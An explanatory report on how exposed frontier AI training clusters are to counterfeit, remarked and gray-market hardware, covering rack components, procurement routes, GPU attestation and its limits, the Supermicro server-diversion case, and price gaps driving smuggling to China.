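# How exposed frontier AI clusters are to counterfeit and gray-market hardware

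## What counts as counterfeit or gray-market hardware, and what an AI cluster buys

A frontier AI cluster is the group of machines a company uses to train its most capable models. It holds tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. It also contains memory, drives, power supplies and optical links. Many firms make these parts, and many more resell them. Electronics of this kind have long attracted counterfeiters, who have sold fake network equipment to American hospitals, schools and military bases. It is much harder to establish whether any frontier cluster contains fakes, because public evidence is scarce. Most of the argument has to rely on how these clusters buy their parts and on fakes found elsewhere.

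### Counterfeit, remarked, used and gray-market parts

A counterfeit part is one that someone misrepresents as to its maker, model, grade or condition. This deliberately broad definition is close to the one in the US defense procurement clause *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), which covers unauthorized copies and alterations, used parts sold as new, and parts with a false grade, serial number or date code. Under the clause, someone must have knowingly mislabeled the part, but not necessarily the seller, since a reseller can pass on a fake in good faith. Some counterfeits are crude. In June 2026, a Chinese shop owner bought a broken Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, for about $222 and found a piece of plastic where the processor should have been, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*.

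A remarked chip is a real chip whose printed markings someone has replaced so that it passes for a better or newer one. The American repair shop Northwest Repair found remarked chips in an RTX 4090 that a customer had bought used on eBay. Forgers had shaved the original markings off the GPU and memory chips and laser-etched false ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake with laser-etched VRAM*. The GPU came from the older RTX 3000 series, and heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* reported that it was on a real 4090 board.

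Used parts sold as new are probably the most common counterfeits. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) puts recycled chips at more than 80% of the counterfeit market, though the figure comes from earlier work and undetected counterfeits can't be counted. Onur Aksoy, a Florida trader, built a business importing Cisco network devices, some of them previously sold or discarded, that counterfeiters in China had altered and repackaged to look like new and more expensive models. A federal court sentenced Aksoy to 78 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024).

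Gray-market hardware, by contrast, is genuine but sold outside the channels its maker approves, often without a warranty or a known history. On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace AI servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but did not know how they had reached China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Nobody has suggested that the Nvidia chips inside were fake. But such a machine lacks a chain of custody, the record of who held it between factory and data center, and someone could swap in a used or altered part during a gap in that record.

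A deliberate implant is a circuit or piece of code added to a device to spy on its owner or sabotage the owner's work. Classifications differ on whether it is a kind of counterfeit. The 2021 paper on memory chips counts tampered chips as counterfeits, while NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), the US standards agency's guide for buyers, lists malicious functionality, counterfeits and poor manufacturing as separate risks. Separating them makes more sense for a cluster's owner, because an implant can be in a genuine part. If an engineer at a design house adds a hidden circuit to a chip's netlist, the plan of its components and connections, the factory will produce a chip that passes every test of origin, and an authorized distributor will sell it with a full warranty. Buying only from approved sellers keeps out most counterfeits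 but does little against this kind of implant.

Counterfeits can weaken security even when no spy is involved. In *The Fake Cisco* (2020), the security company F-Secure examined fake Cisco Catalyst switches that an IT company had unknowingly bought. The investigators were reasonably confident that the switches contained no backdoors, according to Channel Futures' *Counterfeit Cisco Switches Investigation Finds Security Posture Weakened*. However, one of the fakes worked only because its makers had exploited a previously unknown flaw to bypass Secure Boot, a check that stops a device from starting with altered firmware (the software stored in a device that runs it below the operating system). The counterfeiters presumably just wanted a switch that would sell, but the bypass also left it open to tampering by others.

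### What a cluster contains

The parts in a single rack give a fair idea of what an AI cluster needs. The GB300 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled Nvidia rack that connects 72 GPUs closely enough to work as one unit. The counts below follow from the quantities per rack and per tray in Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*. Other designs differ more in the number of parts than in the kinds.

| Part | In one GB300 NVL72 rack | Usual makers | Usual seller to the cluster's owner |
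|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 GPUs | Nvidia, AMD; Google for its TPU | The maker, or a server builder |
| Host processors | 36 | Nvidia, Intel, AMD | A server builder |
| Memory | 18 TB beside the processors, more inside the GPUs | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | A server builder; for loose modules, the maker or a distributor |
| Drives | 90 | Samsung, Micron, Solidigm, Kioxia, Seagate, Western Digital | A server builder, the maker or a distributor |
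| Network cards | 72 adapters and 18 data processing units | Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel | A server builder |
| Switches | 9 trays linking the GPUs, 2 for management | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco | The switch maker or a contract manufacturer |
| Optical modules | Depends on the network outside the rack | InnoLight, Coherent, Eoptolink | The switch maker, the module maker or a reseller |
| Power supplies | 48 | Delta, Lite-On | A server or rack builder |
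| Management controllers | On compute trays, some network cards and power shelves | Aspeed and others | The builder of the board they sit on |

An AI cluster includes more than GPU racks. In those racks, Nvidia's Grace processors come with their memory on the same module, so technicians have no memory sticks to replace. But Nvidia's design also includes 12 ordinary servers to manage the cluster. In the version with Intel processors, each server uses eight standard memory modules, for a total of 96. Such servers cost far less than the GPU racks and probably get less scrutiny, although they control the rest of the cluster.

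AI clusters also need networking hardware. In one layout from Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, 4,608 GPUs need 100 switches and 9,216 cables, or two per GPU, to carry traffic between machines. Longer runs use optical fiber, with a module at each end that converts electrical signals to light and back.

Each of these parts has its own suppliers. A power supply, for example, contains capacitors and power chips that its maker bought from other companies, and the cluster's owner may never learn which ones. Eclypsium's *AI is Critical Infrastructure* puts the number of vendors behind a single AI server in the dozens. Eclypsium sells hardware monitoring, so it benefits from a high number, but the variety of components on any server's circuit boards makes the figure believable.

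### The routes from maker to data center

The shortest route is a direct purchase from the maker. In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) listed cloud companies and AI model makers among its direct customers, along with distributors and server builders. Some of these buyers finish the machines themselves, and others hire a specialist firm, called a system integrator, to do it. Nvidia also lists cloud companies and model makers as indirect customers, which buy its products through someone else, so a buyer's size does not determine whether it buys directly.

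Hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, get much of their hardware through original design manufacturers (ODMs). These are contract makers, such as Quanta and Foxconn, that build servers to a large buyer's order. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, by the IDC analysts Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), puts direct sales by ODMs at 53.9% of all server revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia estimated in *Segment Information*, a note to its annual report for fiscal 2026, that 76% of its data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Many ODMs are Taiwanese, so they are probably the intermediaries between Nvidia and these Western buyers.

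An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, sells servers under its own brand. This route is growing. The ODMs' share had been 60.6% a year earlier, and over that year Dell's rose from 7.7% to 13.4% and Supermicro's from 4.7% to 6.1%. Stolarski and colleagues see demand spreading to governments, ordinary enterprises and neoclouds, which are newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. Few of these buyers can commission their own server designs. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) noted that OEMs sell to data center operators directly or through intermediaries. The authorized channel consists of the maker and the distributors it has approved, so a reseller with the maker's approval still belongs to it. But each additional firm also handles the hardware, and the maker has to trust what that firm says about the final buyer.

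The last source is the open market, which consists of brokers, independent distributors, resellers and online marketplaces that have no contract with the maker. Their stock includes legitimate surplus and equipment from closed data centers, but it can also include stolen goods. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves have taken hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of data-center equipment during shipment and sent hardware on to China.

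Buyers turn to the open market when authorized sellers have nothing to deliver, and Eclypsium cites the GPU shortage as an example. Conditions in 2026 fit that account. According to IDC, the average GPU server cost nearly $170,200 in the second quarter, up from about $118,600 a year earlier, and vendors blamed the AI-driven memory shortage and the rationing of other components. But IDC also reports that buyers responded by ordering further ahead, and a company that has secured its supply a year in advance has little need for brokers. Smaller and later buyers are most likely to run short.

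A company's hardware can arrive by more than one route. A hyperscaler may buy its racks from an ODM under a strict contract, then three years later replace a dead drive with one from a broker because the maker has stopped producing that model. The ODM may itself have bought a scarce component on the open market to meet a deadline.

### What a bad part can do

The most certain harm is lost money. A buyer who pays for a new part and gets an old one loses the difference in value, and the warranty on gray-market hardware may be void. Aksoy's companies took in more than $100 million.

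Aksoy's devices often failed or malfunctioned, sometimes causing tens of thousands of dollars in damage to a customer's network. Unreliable parts do more harm in a training cluster, because thousands of accelerators work on one calculation in step. When a part fails, the whole job may have to stop and restart from its last saved state, so a cheap component can leave very expensive ones idle.

The remaining harm is loss of secrecy or integrity, which means that someone reads private data or changes it without anyone noticing. For an AI company, this data includes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which a rival or a foreign government might want. How much harm a bad part can do here depends on whether it runs firmware that someone could have altered and what that firmware can access.

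Hostile firmware in a drive could copy or alter whatever the owner stores there, and it could also try to read unrelated parts of the server's main memory. Normally, to read a file, the operating system places a request in main memory. The drive's controller fetches the request and writes the file's contents straight into memory, without the main processor copying anything. Engineers call this direct memory access, and they use it for speed. All drives that connect over PCIe, the standard internal link for add-on hardware, work this way, and Lenovo Press lists only such drives for Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack. A unit in the processor called the IOMMU can confine each device to the memory that the operating system assigns it, if the operators have switched it on and configured it well. Encrypting files before they reach the drive protects the stored copies.

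Accelerators and network cards also have direct access to memory. Nvidia advertises that the network cards in this rack support remote direct memory access, which lets another machine read memory that software has opened to it. The rack's 18 data processing units are network cards with their own processors. They run independently of the host, and in Nvidia's design the traffic they carry to the host passes through their software first. Management controllers are small computers that let operators restart a server, reinstall its software or update its firmware remotely, even while the main processor is off, so anyone who controls one can usually take over the server.

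Other parts carry or hold data but cannot fetch it on their own. A switch runs an operating system and can copy or change the traffic that crosses it, unless the machines at either end encrypt that traffic, but it cannot access a host's memory on its own. An optical module has a small controller with firmware, but it only converts signals and would need extra hardware to interpret them at hundreds of gigabits a second. A memory module holds the weights while the processor works on them. It only responds to requests and has no path to the outside, so a bad one is far more likely to corrupt data than to leak it.

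Power supplies handle no data, but they do run firmware. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* shows that each power shelf in a comparable Nvidia rack has a port for its management controller. An attacker who got inside one could cut the power, or conceivably use that port to get into the management network. A capacitor has no firmware or data connection, so the worst a fake one can do is fail early and damage a circuit board. A fake drive from the same broker might fail early too, but it also puts a small computer of unknown history next to the server's memory. Most such computers will be harmless, since most counterfeiters are after money.

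### Three questions about any purchase

The US defense clause requires contractors to choose their tests based on the chance of receiving a counterfeit, the chance that a test will catch it, and the consequences if it is installed. For an AI cluster, the consequences are the three harms. Estimating the two probabilities means answering three questions, which apply to a rack of GPUs as well as to a spare fan.

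Very few factories in the world could copy a current Nvidia accelerator, so a forger has to start with a real chip and misstate its model or history. Simpler parts are easier to fake. ServeTheHome's *Fake Cisco Switches in the Supply Chain Uncovered* mentions fake Intel network adapters and counterfeit Intel server processors offered on Amazon. Buyers can still have trouble telling whether an accelerator is genuine. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of two H100 cards asked whether they were counterfeit or refurbished. The cards looked fine except for warranty stickers that seemed out of place and a device ID the owner doubted. The reply recommended attestation, a cryptographic check in which a device proves its identity and reports which firmware it runs.

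**Does the part pass through the open market?** This matters because even a convincing fake can't harm a buyer it never reaches. The answer has to cover the part's whole life, including repairs, as well as purchases by the firms that built it.

Ordinary use exposes some fake or misrepresented parts sooner than others. The plastic GPU could never have run, and no test bench recognized the re-marked one. Acceptance testing, the inspection and heavy-load tests that new hardware must pass before it enters service, will catch parts like these on the first day. The fake Cisco switches, however, carried traffic normally until a software upgrade in the fall of 2019 made some of them fail, and F-Secure noted that counterfeit devices quite often run smoothly for a long time. A used part sold as new can be even harder to catch, because it is the real product and works like a new one until it fails.

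## An Nvidia rack bought directly by a hyperscaler

A hyperscaler that orders Nvidia's newest rack is about as well protected against counterfeits as any buyer of AI hardware can be. The GPUs are close to impossible to copy, and the product is so recent that there are hardly any used ones to pass off as new. The protection is much weaker for the cheaper parts around the GPUs.

### From the chip factory to the data hall

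The rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack. It also has 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, but these are new versions, named Rubin and Vera. Production shipments began in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and the platform brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

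A Rubin GPU starts at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC makes two large dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and mounts them in a single package with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory from suppliers such as SK hynix and Samsung. From then on, the processor and its memory travel as one sealed part.

*Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the next steps. Wistron and Foxconn are the main firms that solder the packages to circuit boards, with two GPUs and one Vera processor on each. A tray maker then slots two of these boards into a metal chassis, along with modules for networking, power and management. Finally, an ODM or OEM installs the trays in a rack. The industry calls a finished board level 6, a finished tray level 10 and a finished rack level 11.

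One company can do most of the work of building and delivering a rack. Foxconn's subsidiary Ingrasys assembled the first production Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and shipped it to Microsoft, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產*. Each rack has 18 compute trays, and robot arms build about one tray a minute.

The builder tests the hardware at both the tray and the rack stage. ASUS (2026), which makes its own version of the rack, lists checks of the startup firmware and management controllers, repeated power cycling, stress tests, Nvidia's diagnostic software and a measurement of the whole rack's performance. ASUS then runs the equipment under power to bring out early failures. That list comes from a press release, but the steps are ordinary for expensive servers, and Foxconn presumably does something similar. Their main purpose is to find bad assembly.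 They would also expose a GPU slower than labeled, but probably not a healthy used part or a hidden implant.

ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), which covered photographs of a delivery to Microsoft, reports that the finished rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and is fragile enough to need special transport. A thief could still steal the whole truck, but secretly replacing a GPU in transit would be much harder, because it would require opening a liquid-cooled tray and removing a factory-soldered part. The hyperscaler can also compare the serial numbers in the delivered rack with those the factory recorded.

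The rack then goes through acceptance testing in the data hall. Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers took about a month to put Vera Rubin systems into production, half the time the previous generation took. A counterfeit part that failed within weeks would therefore probably do so before any customer's job depended on it.

Ordinary defects are a much bigger worry at this stage. Nvidia warns investors that the complexity of its data-center systems has caused production delays, quality issues and higher warranty costs. Chu and colleagues report that cables inside the trays of the GB200 and GB300 racks were a major point of failure because workers could easily damage them during assembly. Nvidia removed those cables from the new trays.

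### Who builds the tray now

In 2025, J.P. Morgan analysts predicted a larger change, in which Nvidia would ship its partners complete Vera Rubin trays with processors, GPUs and cooling already installed, leaving the ODMs little to design (Tom's Hardware, *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*). The information was unofficial. When an analyst raised the idea on Wistron's earnings call, the company said it was still handling the work (TrendForce, 2025).

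The prediction seems to have been right about design but only partly right about manufacturing. Nvidia now dictates nearly all of the tray's design, but Chu and colleagues name the contract manufacturers Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron as the only firms able to build it on automated lines. Smaller server companies can order trays from them or assemble the modules by hand. Some larger ones also still make their own, since ASUS was advertising its own automated tray production in November 2026. It is unclear whether Nvidia ever formally owns the finished trays, but ownership matters less for counterfeiting than who handles them.

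Fewer companies now handle the hardware on its way into a rack. For the previous generation, Nvidia sold finished boards to many tray makers, which added cooling plates, cables and network cards in their own plants. Now the cooling plate is attached at the board stage, and the modules plug directly into one another. A hyperscaler can have one company do all three stages of work that could previously be split among three companies. This leaves fewer gaps in the chain of custody, but carelessness or dishonesty at one plant would affect a larger share of the world's racks.

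The number of parts suppliers has not fallen in the same way. Nvidia (2026) counts hundreds of partners behind Vera Rubin, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries. A counterfeit in a new rack would most likely come in through one of these partners, as a small component that one of the partner's own suppliers bought on the open market.

Hyperscalers also replace some of Nvidia's modules with their own. Nvidia permits this for the power module, the management modules and the data processing unit. Chu and colleagues expect most hyperscalers to install their own data processing units, partly because Nvidia's is expensive. The management modules and the data processing unit are among the parts with the most access to a server, so a hyperscaler may prefer to design them and choose who makes them. But the hyperscaler then has to check these parts too, and Nvidia's assurances about its own hardware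 don't cover them.

### Who pays Nvidia

"Bought directly" refers to who pays whom, which reveals little about the route the hardware takes. A hyperscaler can buy the GPUs from Nvidia and have an ODM build them into racks, or it can buy finished racks from an ODM that buys the GPUs from Nvidia itself. The same Foxconn plant might build the racks either way.

Nvidia lists cloud companies among both its direct and its indirect customers. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia sold $48.7 billion of data-center products to hyperscalers, out of $89.0 billion in all. It doesn't disclose how much of that the hyperscalers bought directly.

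Nvidia reports revenue by the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, which gives a rough idea of who buys the hardware first. Customers in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of the quarter's $96.2 billion in total revenue, three times their total a year earlier. These buyers are probably mostly ODMs, so a large and growing share of the hardware belongs to another company before its final owner pays for it. American customers accounted for $60.1 billion, but they include server companies such as Dell and Supermicro as well as the hyperscalers.

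Nvidia also reports its largest direct customers without naming them. It reported only one for the July quarter, at 16% of revenue. For the next quarter it reported three, at 14%, 11% and 11%, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Any of these customers could be a hyperscaler or a company that builds servers for several hyperscalers.

The two arrangements carry a fairly similar risk of counterfeits as long as the ODM gets its GPUs from Nvidia. Nvidia knows which GPUs it sent to which factory, and the hyperscaler has a contract with the factory. The origin of the parts that the ODM buys itself is less certain. If the hyperscaler's contract doesn't name approved sources for them, the ODM's purchasing department decides where they come from.

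### AMD's rack and Google's TPU

Who buys the memory depends on the rack's design. Nvidia buys it for the Vera processors itself. Chu and colleagues report that for Helios, AMD's competing rack, AMD supplies about 55 terabytes of one type of memory with its boards, and the rack's assembler finds another 55 terabytes of ordinary server memory on its own. Their concern is price, since assemblers pay more than Nvidia does when memory is scarce. The arrangement also means that a second company chooses the supplier for half the rack's main memory, possibly during a shortage.

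Google's TPU avoids some of the commercial intermediaries. Google designs the chip with partners such as Broadcom, TSMC manufactures it, and contract makers put it on boards and into racks, so it passes through about as many factories as an Nvidia rack and involves some of the same firms. Foxconn works on cooling, trays and racks for servers with customers' in-house chips, and 聯合新聞網 reports that the company expects its share of that market to rise sharply in 2026.

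Google designs the TPU and is its main buyer, so it can check every chip against its own production records without asking an outside vendor whether a serial number is real. For years, Google kept its data-center TPUs in its own buildings and rented out access to them. It has begun to supply some to other companies, but there is still little secondhand trade in TPUs compared with Nvidia's cards, so a forger would have few buyers for a fake one. The small parts on a TPU board carry much the same risk as those on an Nvidia board, because a capacitor's history doesn't depend on who designed the processor.

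### Why a working fake is implausible

A Rubin GPU is expensive enough to tempt forgers, but it would be hard to copy because it has 336 billion transistors. A forger would need Nvidia's design files and the cooperation of one of the few factories able to make such a chip, which would be risking its legitimate business.

Memory is another obstacle for a forger. Nvidia asked for memory that runs well above the industry-standard speed, and in February 2026 Chu and colleagues wrote that suppliers were struggling to deliver it. They thought Micron, one of only three large makers of high-bandwidth memory, had effectively lost its chance to supply Rubin. A forger would have to make better memory than Micron, or get the right chips from one of its rivals, and then bond them into the package beside the processor.

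Even then, a counterfeit GPU would have to run Nvidia's software and keep up with the other 71 GPUs in its rack. A dummy chip would fail when someone first switched on the tray. An older Nvidia chip with new markings would not work either, because it would have the wrong connections for the board and could not match Rubin's speed. There is no publicly known case of a counterfeit accelerator in a rack that a hyperscaler bought this way.

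The fake RTX 4090s of 2026 show how well forgers can copy a GPU. A plastic "GPU" found in China in June had the right model number but a date code that implied it was made in 2030, according to TechSpot. The lettering was also wrong, a QR code was missing and the memory chips were fake. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a better fake, which a customer had bought for about $350 and a Russian repair specialist later examined. Its makers had copied the package and its markings and soldered the dummy to the board as a factory would. The specialist had to remove the parts to find that the contacts were wrong and that the memory was apparently an older type.

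Neither card would have passed a test, but the sellers didn't have to offer one because the first card was sold as broken and the second as a bare board without a cooler, for a buyer who wanted a repair project. In other cases forgers used real but older chips. TechSpot mentions a technician in China who found RTX 3080 or 3090 dies in three of four RTX 4090s that had come in for repair. All these forgeries depend on a buyer who pays before running the card, whereas a hyperscaler runs the hardware first and knows where to find the seller if something is wrong.

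Genuine but used GPUs are a more plausible problem. Few used Vera Rubin GPUs exist so far, but GB300 racks have been in service for longer. For a used board to end up in a new rack, someone at the factory would have to install a customer's returned board as new, perhaps after a repair. The board would pass most tests, but the hyperscaler could detect it by checking its serial number against Nvidia's shipping records.

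### What attestation checks

On Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs, attestation works roughly as follows.

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia gives each GPU a private key, a secret number that stays inside the chip. It also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The buyer's software sends the GPU a new random number. This prevents an attacker from recording an old reply and playing it back.
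3. The GPU replies with a signed report that includes the random number and a set of measurements of its firmware and settings. A measurement is a hash, a short string calculated from the firmware that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit.
4. The software checks the signature and then the chain of certificates behind it. Another certificate vouches for the chip's own, and so on up to a root certificate that belongs to Nvidia. The software also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
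5. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia has published and signed for that version of the firmware.

If every step succeeds, the report came from a genuine Nvidia GPU running firmware that Nvidia released. A copied chip would fail because it has no key with a valid certificate, and a real chip with altered firmware should fail at the last step.

This check depends on the keys staying secret and on Nvidia's firmware being sound. It also shows only that a genuine GPU replied, but an attacker who controlled the server could pass the random number to a real GPU somewhere else and return its answer. A hyperscaler that runs the check on its own machines has little reason to worry about this. It matters more to a customer who rents a server and never sees it.

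### The two doubtful H100s

The thread *GPU authenticity* on Nvidia's forum involves a very different buyer, but it clearly shows the limits of attestation. The owner had bought two used H100 PCIe cards, which fit an ordinary server slot. Each card reported the device ID 0x2330. According to the documentation, that ID belongs to the SXM5 version, a module that fits only on a special Nvidia board, and a PCIe card should report 0x2331.

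To run Nvidia's open-source attestation tools, as the reply recommended, the owner would first have to switch the GPU into confidential computing mode, which protects data from the rest of the server while the GPU works on it. The server would also need an Intel or AMD processor with a matching feature and a virtual machine set up to use it. This is routine work for a hyperscaler but demanding for someone with two secondhand cards.

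It also might not have settled the question. According to the same reply, someone could remove the chip from an SXM5 module and solder it to a PCIe card. If the resulting card worked, it would pass, because the chip is a genuine Nvidia H100. That would fit the device ID the owner had found. Someone might do this because an SXM5 module is of little use without its special board, while a PCIe card can go into many servers. Nobody in the thread showed that this had happened, and a card with the wrong firmware might also report the wrong ID. The best clue came from comparing the device ID with the documentation, which takes a minute and needs no cryptography.

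Attestation also can't show how long a GPU has been in use. After three years of training models, a chip still has its original key, and once updated it runs the same firmware as a new one. Years of heating and cooling may have weakened the solder beneath it without changing anything in the attestation report. Nvidia's data-center GPUs keep a permanent record of faulty memory rows replaced with spares, and a long record suggests heavy use. But many GPUs run for years without such a fault, so an empty record is only weak evidence that a GPU is new.

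The check doesn't cover most of the rack. Some other chips, including the switches that connect the GPUs, can be attested separately. The host's startup firmware has its own check, which relies on a security chip in one of the modules that hyperscalers often design themselves. Capacitors, connectors and ordinary memory modules generally have no signing key. The memory matters more than it did in the GB300 rack, where it came on the same module as the processor. Each Vera processor has eight socketed memory modules, or 288 in a full rack, and a technician can replace any of them without affecting the GPUs' certificates.

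## Diverted Nvidia servers and the buyers who end up with them

Because the United States bars companies from selling Nvidia's most advanced accelerators to China without a license, many of these chips get there through intermediaries in other countries. One smuggling case involved thousands of fake servers meant to fool inspectors, but the machines that went to China were genuine. A buyer at the end of such a route usually gets real Nvidia chips, but gets no reliable record of who has handled them and no help from Nvidia when they fail.

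### The Supermicro case

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the server maker Supermicro. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment doesn't name the company, but Supermicro identified all three in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

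The US Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecutors' account. Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the court papers, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The release puts a figure on the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China, though news reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

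As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

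Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working copies of Supermicro servers to show auditors where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some stood in a rented warehouse during a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. They unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded the work.

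Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China when the inspectors arrived. They do not allege that the group put counterfeit parts into customers' machines, though some web pages wrongly claim that it did. The source of the stickers is less clear. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that workers took them off the real servers, whereas the Justice Department mentions only the boxes and the replicas. If Tom's Hardware is right, some genuine servers reached their buyers without the labels that would help to trace them.

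Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The charges against Liaw remain allegations, although Sun's plea makes the general story of the diversion hard to dispute.

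### What a label or a warehouse visit can establish

Anyone who had picked a few boxes at random and connected the contents to power would have discovered within minutes that the replicas had no working electronics. Inspectors had an excuse not to try this, since nobody expects a boxed server in a warehouse to be running. But storing the servers in a warehouse was itself suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that had spent billions of dollars on them would normally want them in a data center earning money.

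Reviews of paperwork did no better. After Supermicro's auditor resigned in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that dates in the court records indicate the alleged smuggling was going on at the time. A sample of 11 could easily have missed Company-1. A second inquiry ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the alleged smuggling, but Supermicro gave few details of the inquiry's findings.

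To find out which machine is present, a buyer has to turn it on, read the serial numbers stored in its electronics and compare them with the maker's records. Attestation is a further check on the GPUs. Outside inspection isn't enough, because a serial-number sticker may not match the machine, a photograph shows only the case, and a warehouse visit may show only boxes. A seller who passes an inspection can still deliver different hardware later, so the check should happen at delivery, on the buyer's own premises.

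Smugglers also relabel good hardware to make it look worthless. In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and a company Hsu owned pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas' *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Prosecutors allege that workers for another defendant, Fanyue Gong, peeled the Nvidia labels off GPUs in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist. These GPUs literally fit the definition of a counterfeit, because the new labels misrepresented their maker. But the relabeling was meant to deceive export officials, and the chips would have worked as well as any others. A later buyer could have trouble telling such a GPU from one that a forger had relabeled for profit.

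### Why the hardware flows toward China

This trade is mostly a Chinese problem because the servers sell for much more in China. The usual benchmark is a server with eight B300 GPUs, from the generation before Vera Rubin. In April 2026 it cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Sources in the trade attributed the Chinese price to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling that followed Liaw's arrest.

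The gap then widened. By October 10, dealers in Shenzhen, the center of China's electronics trade, were asking more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million), according to *倒卖B300* in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* gives $2.8 million for the same month. By late November, the highest quotes had reached $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

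| Date | Eight-GPU B300 server outside China | The same server in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $500,000 | About 4 million yuan (under $600,000) | The Standard |
| April 2026 | About $550,000 | About $1 million | The Standard |
| October 2026 | About $600,000 | $2.5 million to $2.8 million | 财经杂志, Tom's Hardware |
| November 2026 | $500,000 to $600,000 | Up to $3.4 million | Ferreira, Dir.bg |

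Tom's Hardware describes the $600,000 product in its October figure as a "rack", but that is the going rate for a server with eight GPUs. At the same price per GPU, a rack of 72 would cost around $5 million. A reader who took "rack" literally would wrongly conclude that racks sell for less in China than in America.

Most of the Chinese figures are asking prices, and some of the servers may not exist. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, Washington Post reporters who visited Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market saw Nvidia gaming and workstation cards but could not verify that the B300 servers on offer were there. Rental prices are better evidence because customers pay them for machines that run. In China, B300 rents rose by nearly 10% in the second half of November, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). In the United States, the hourly rent for a B300 fell from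 $7.72 in October to $7.19 at the end of November.

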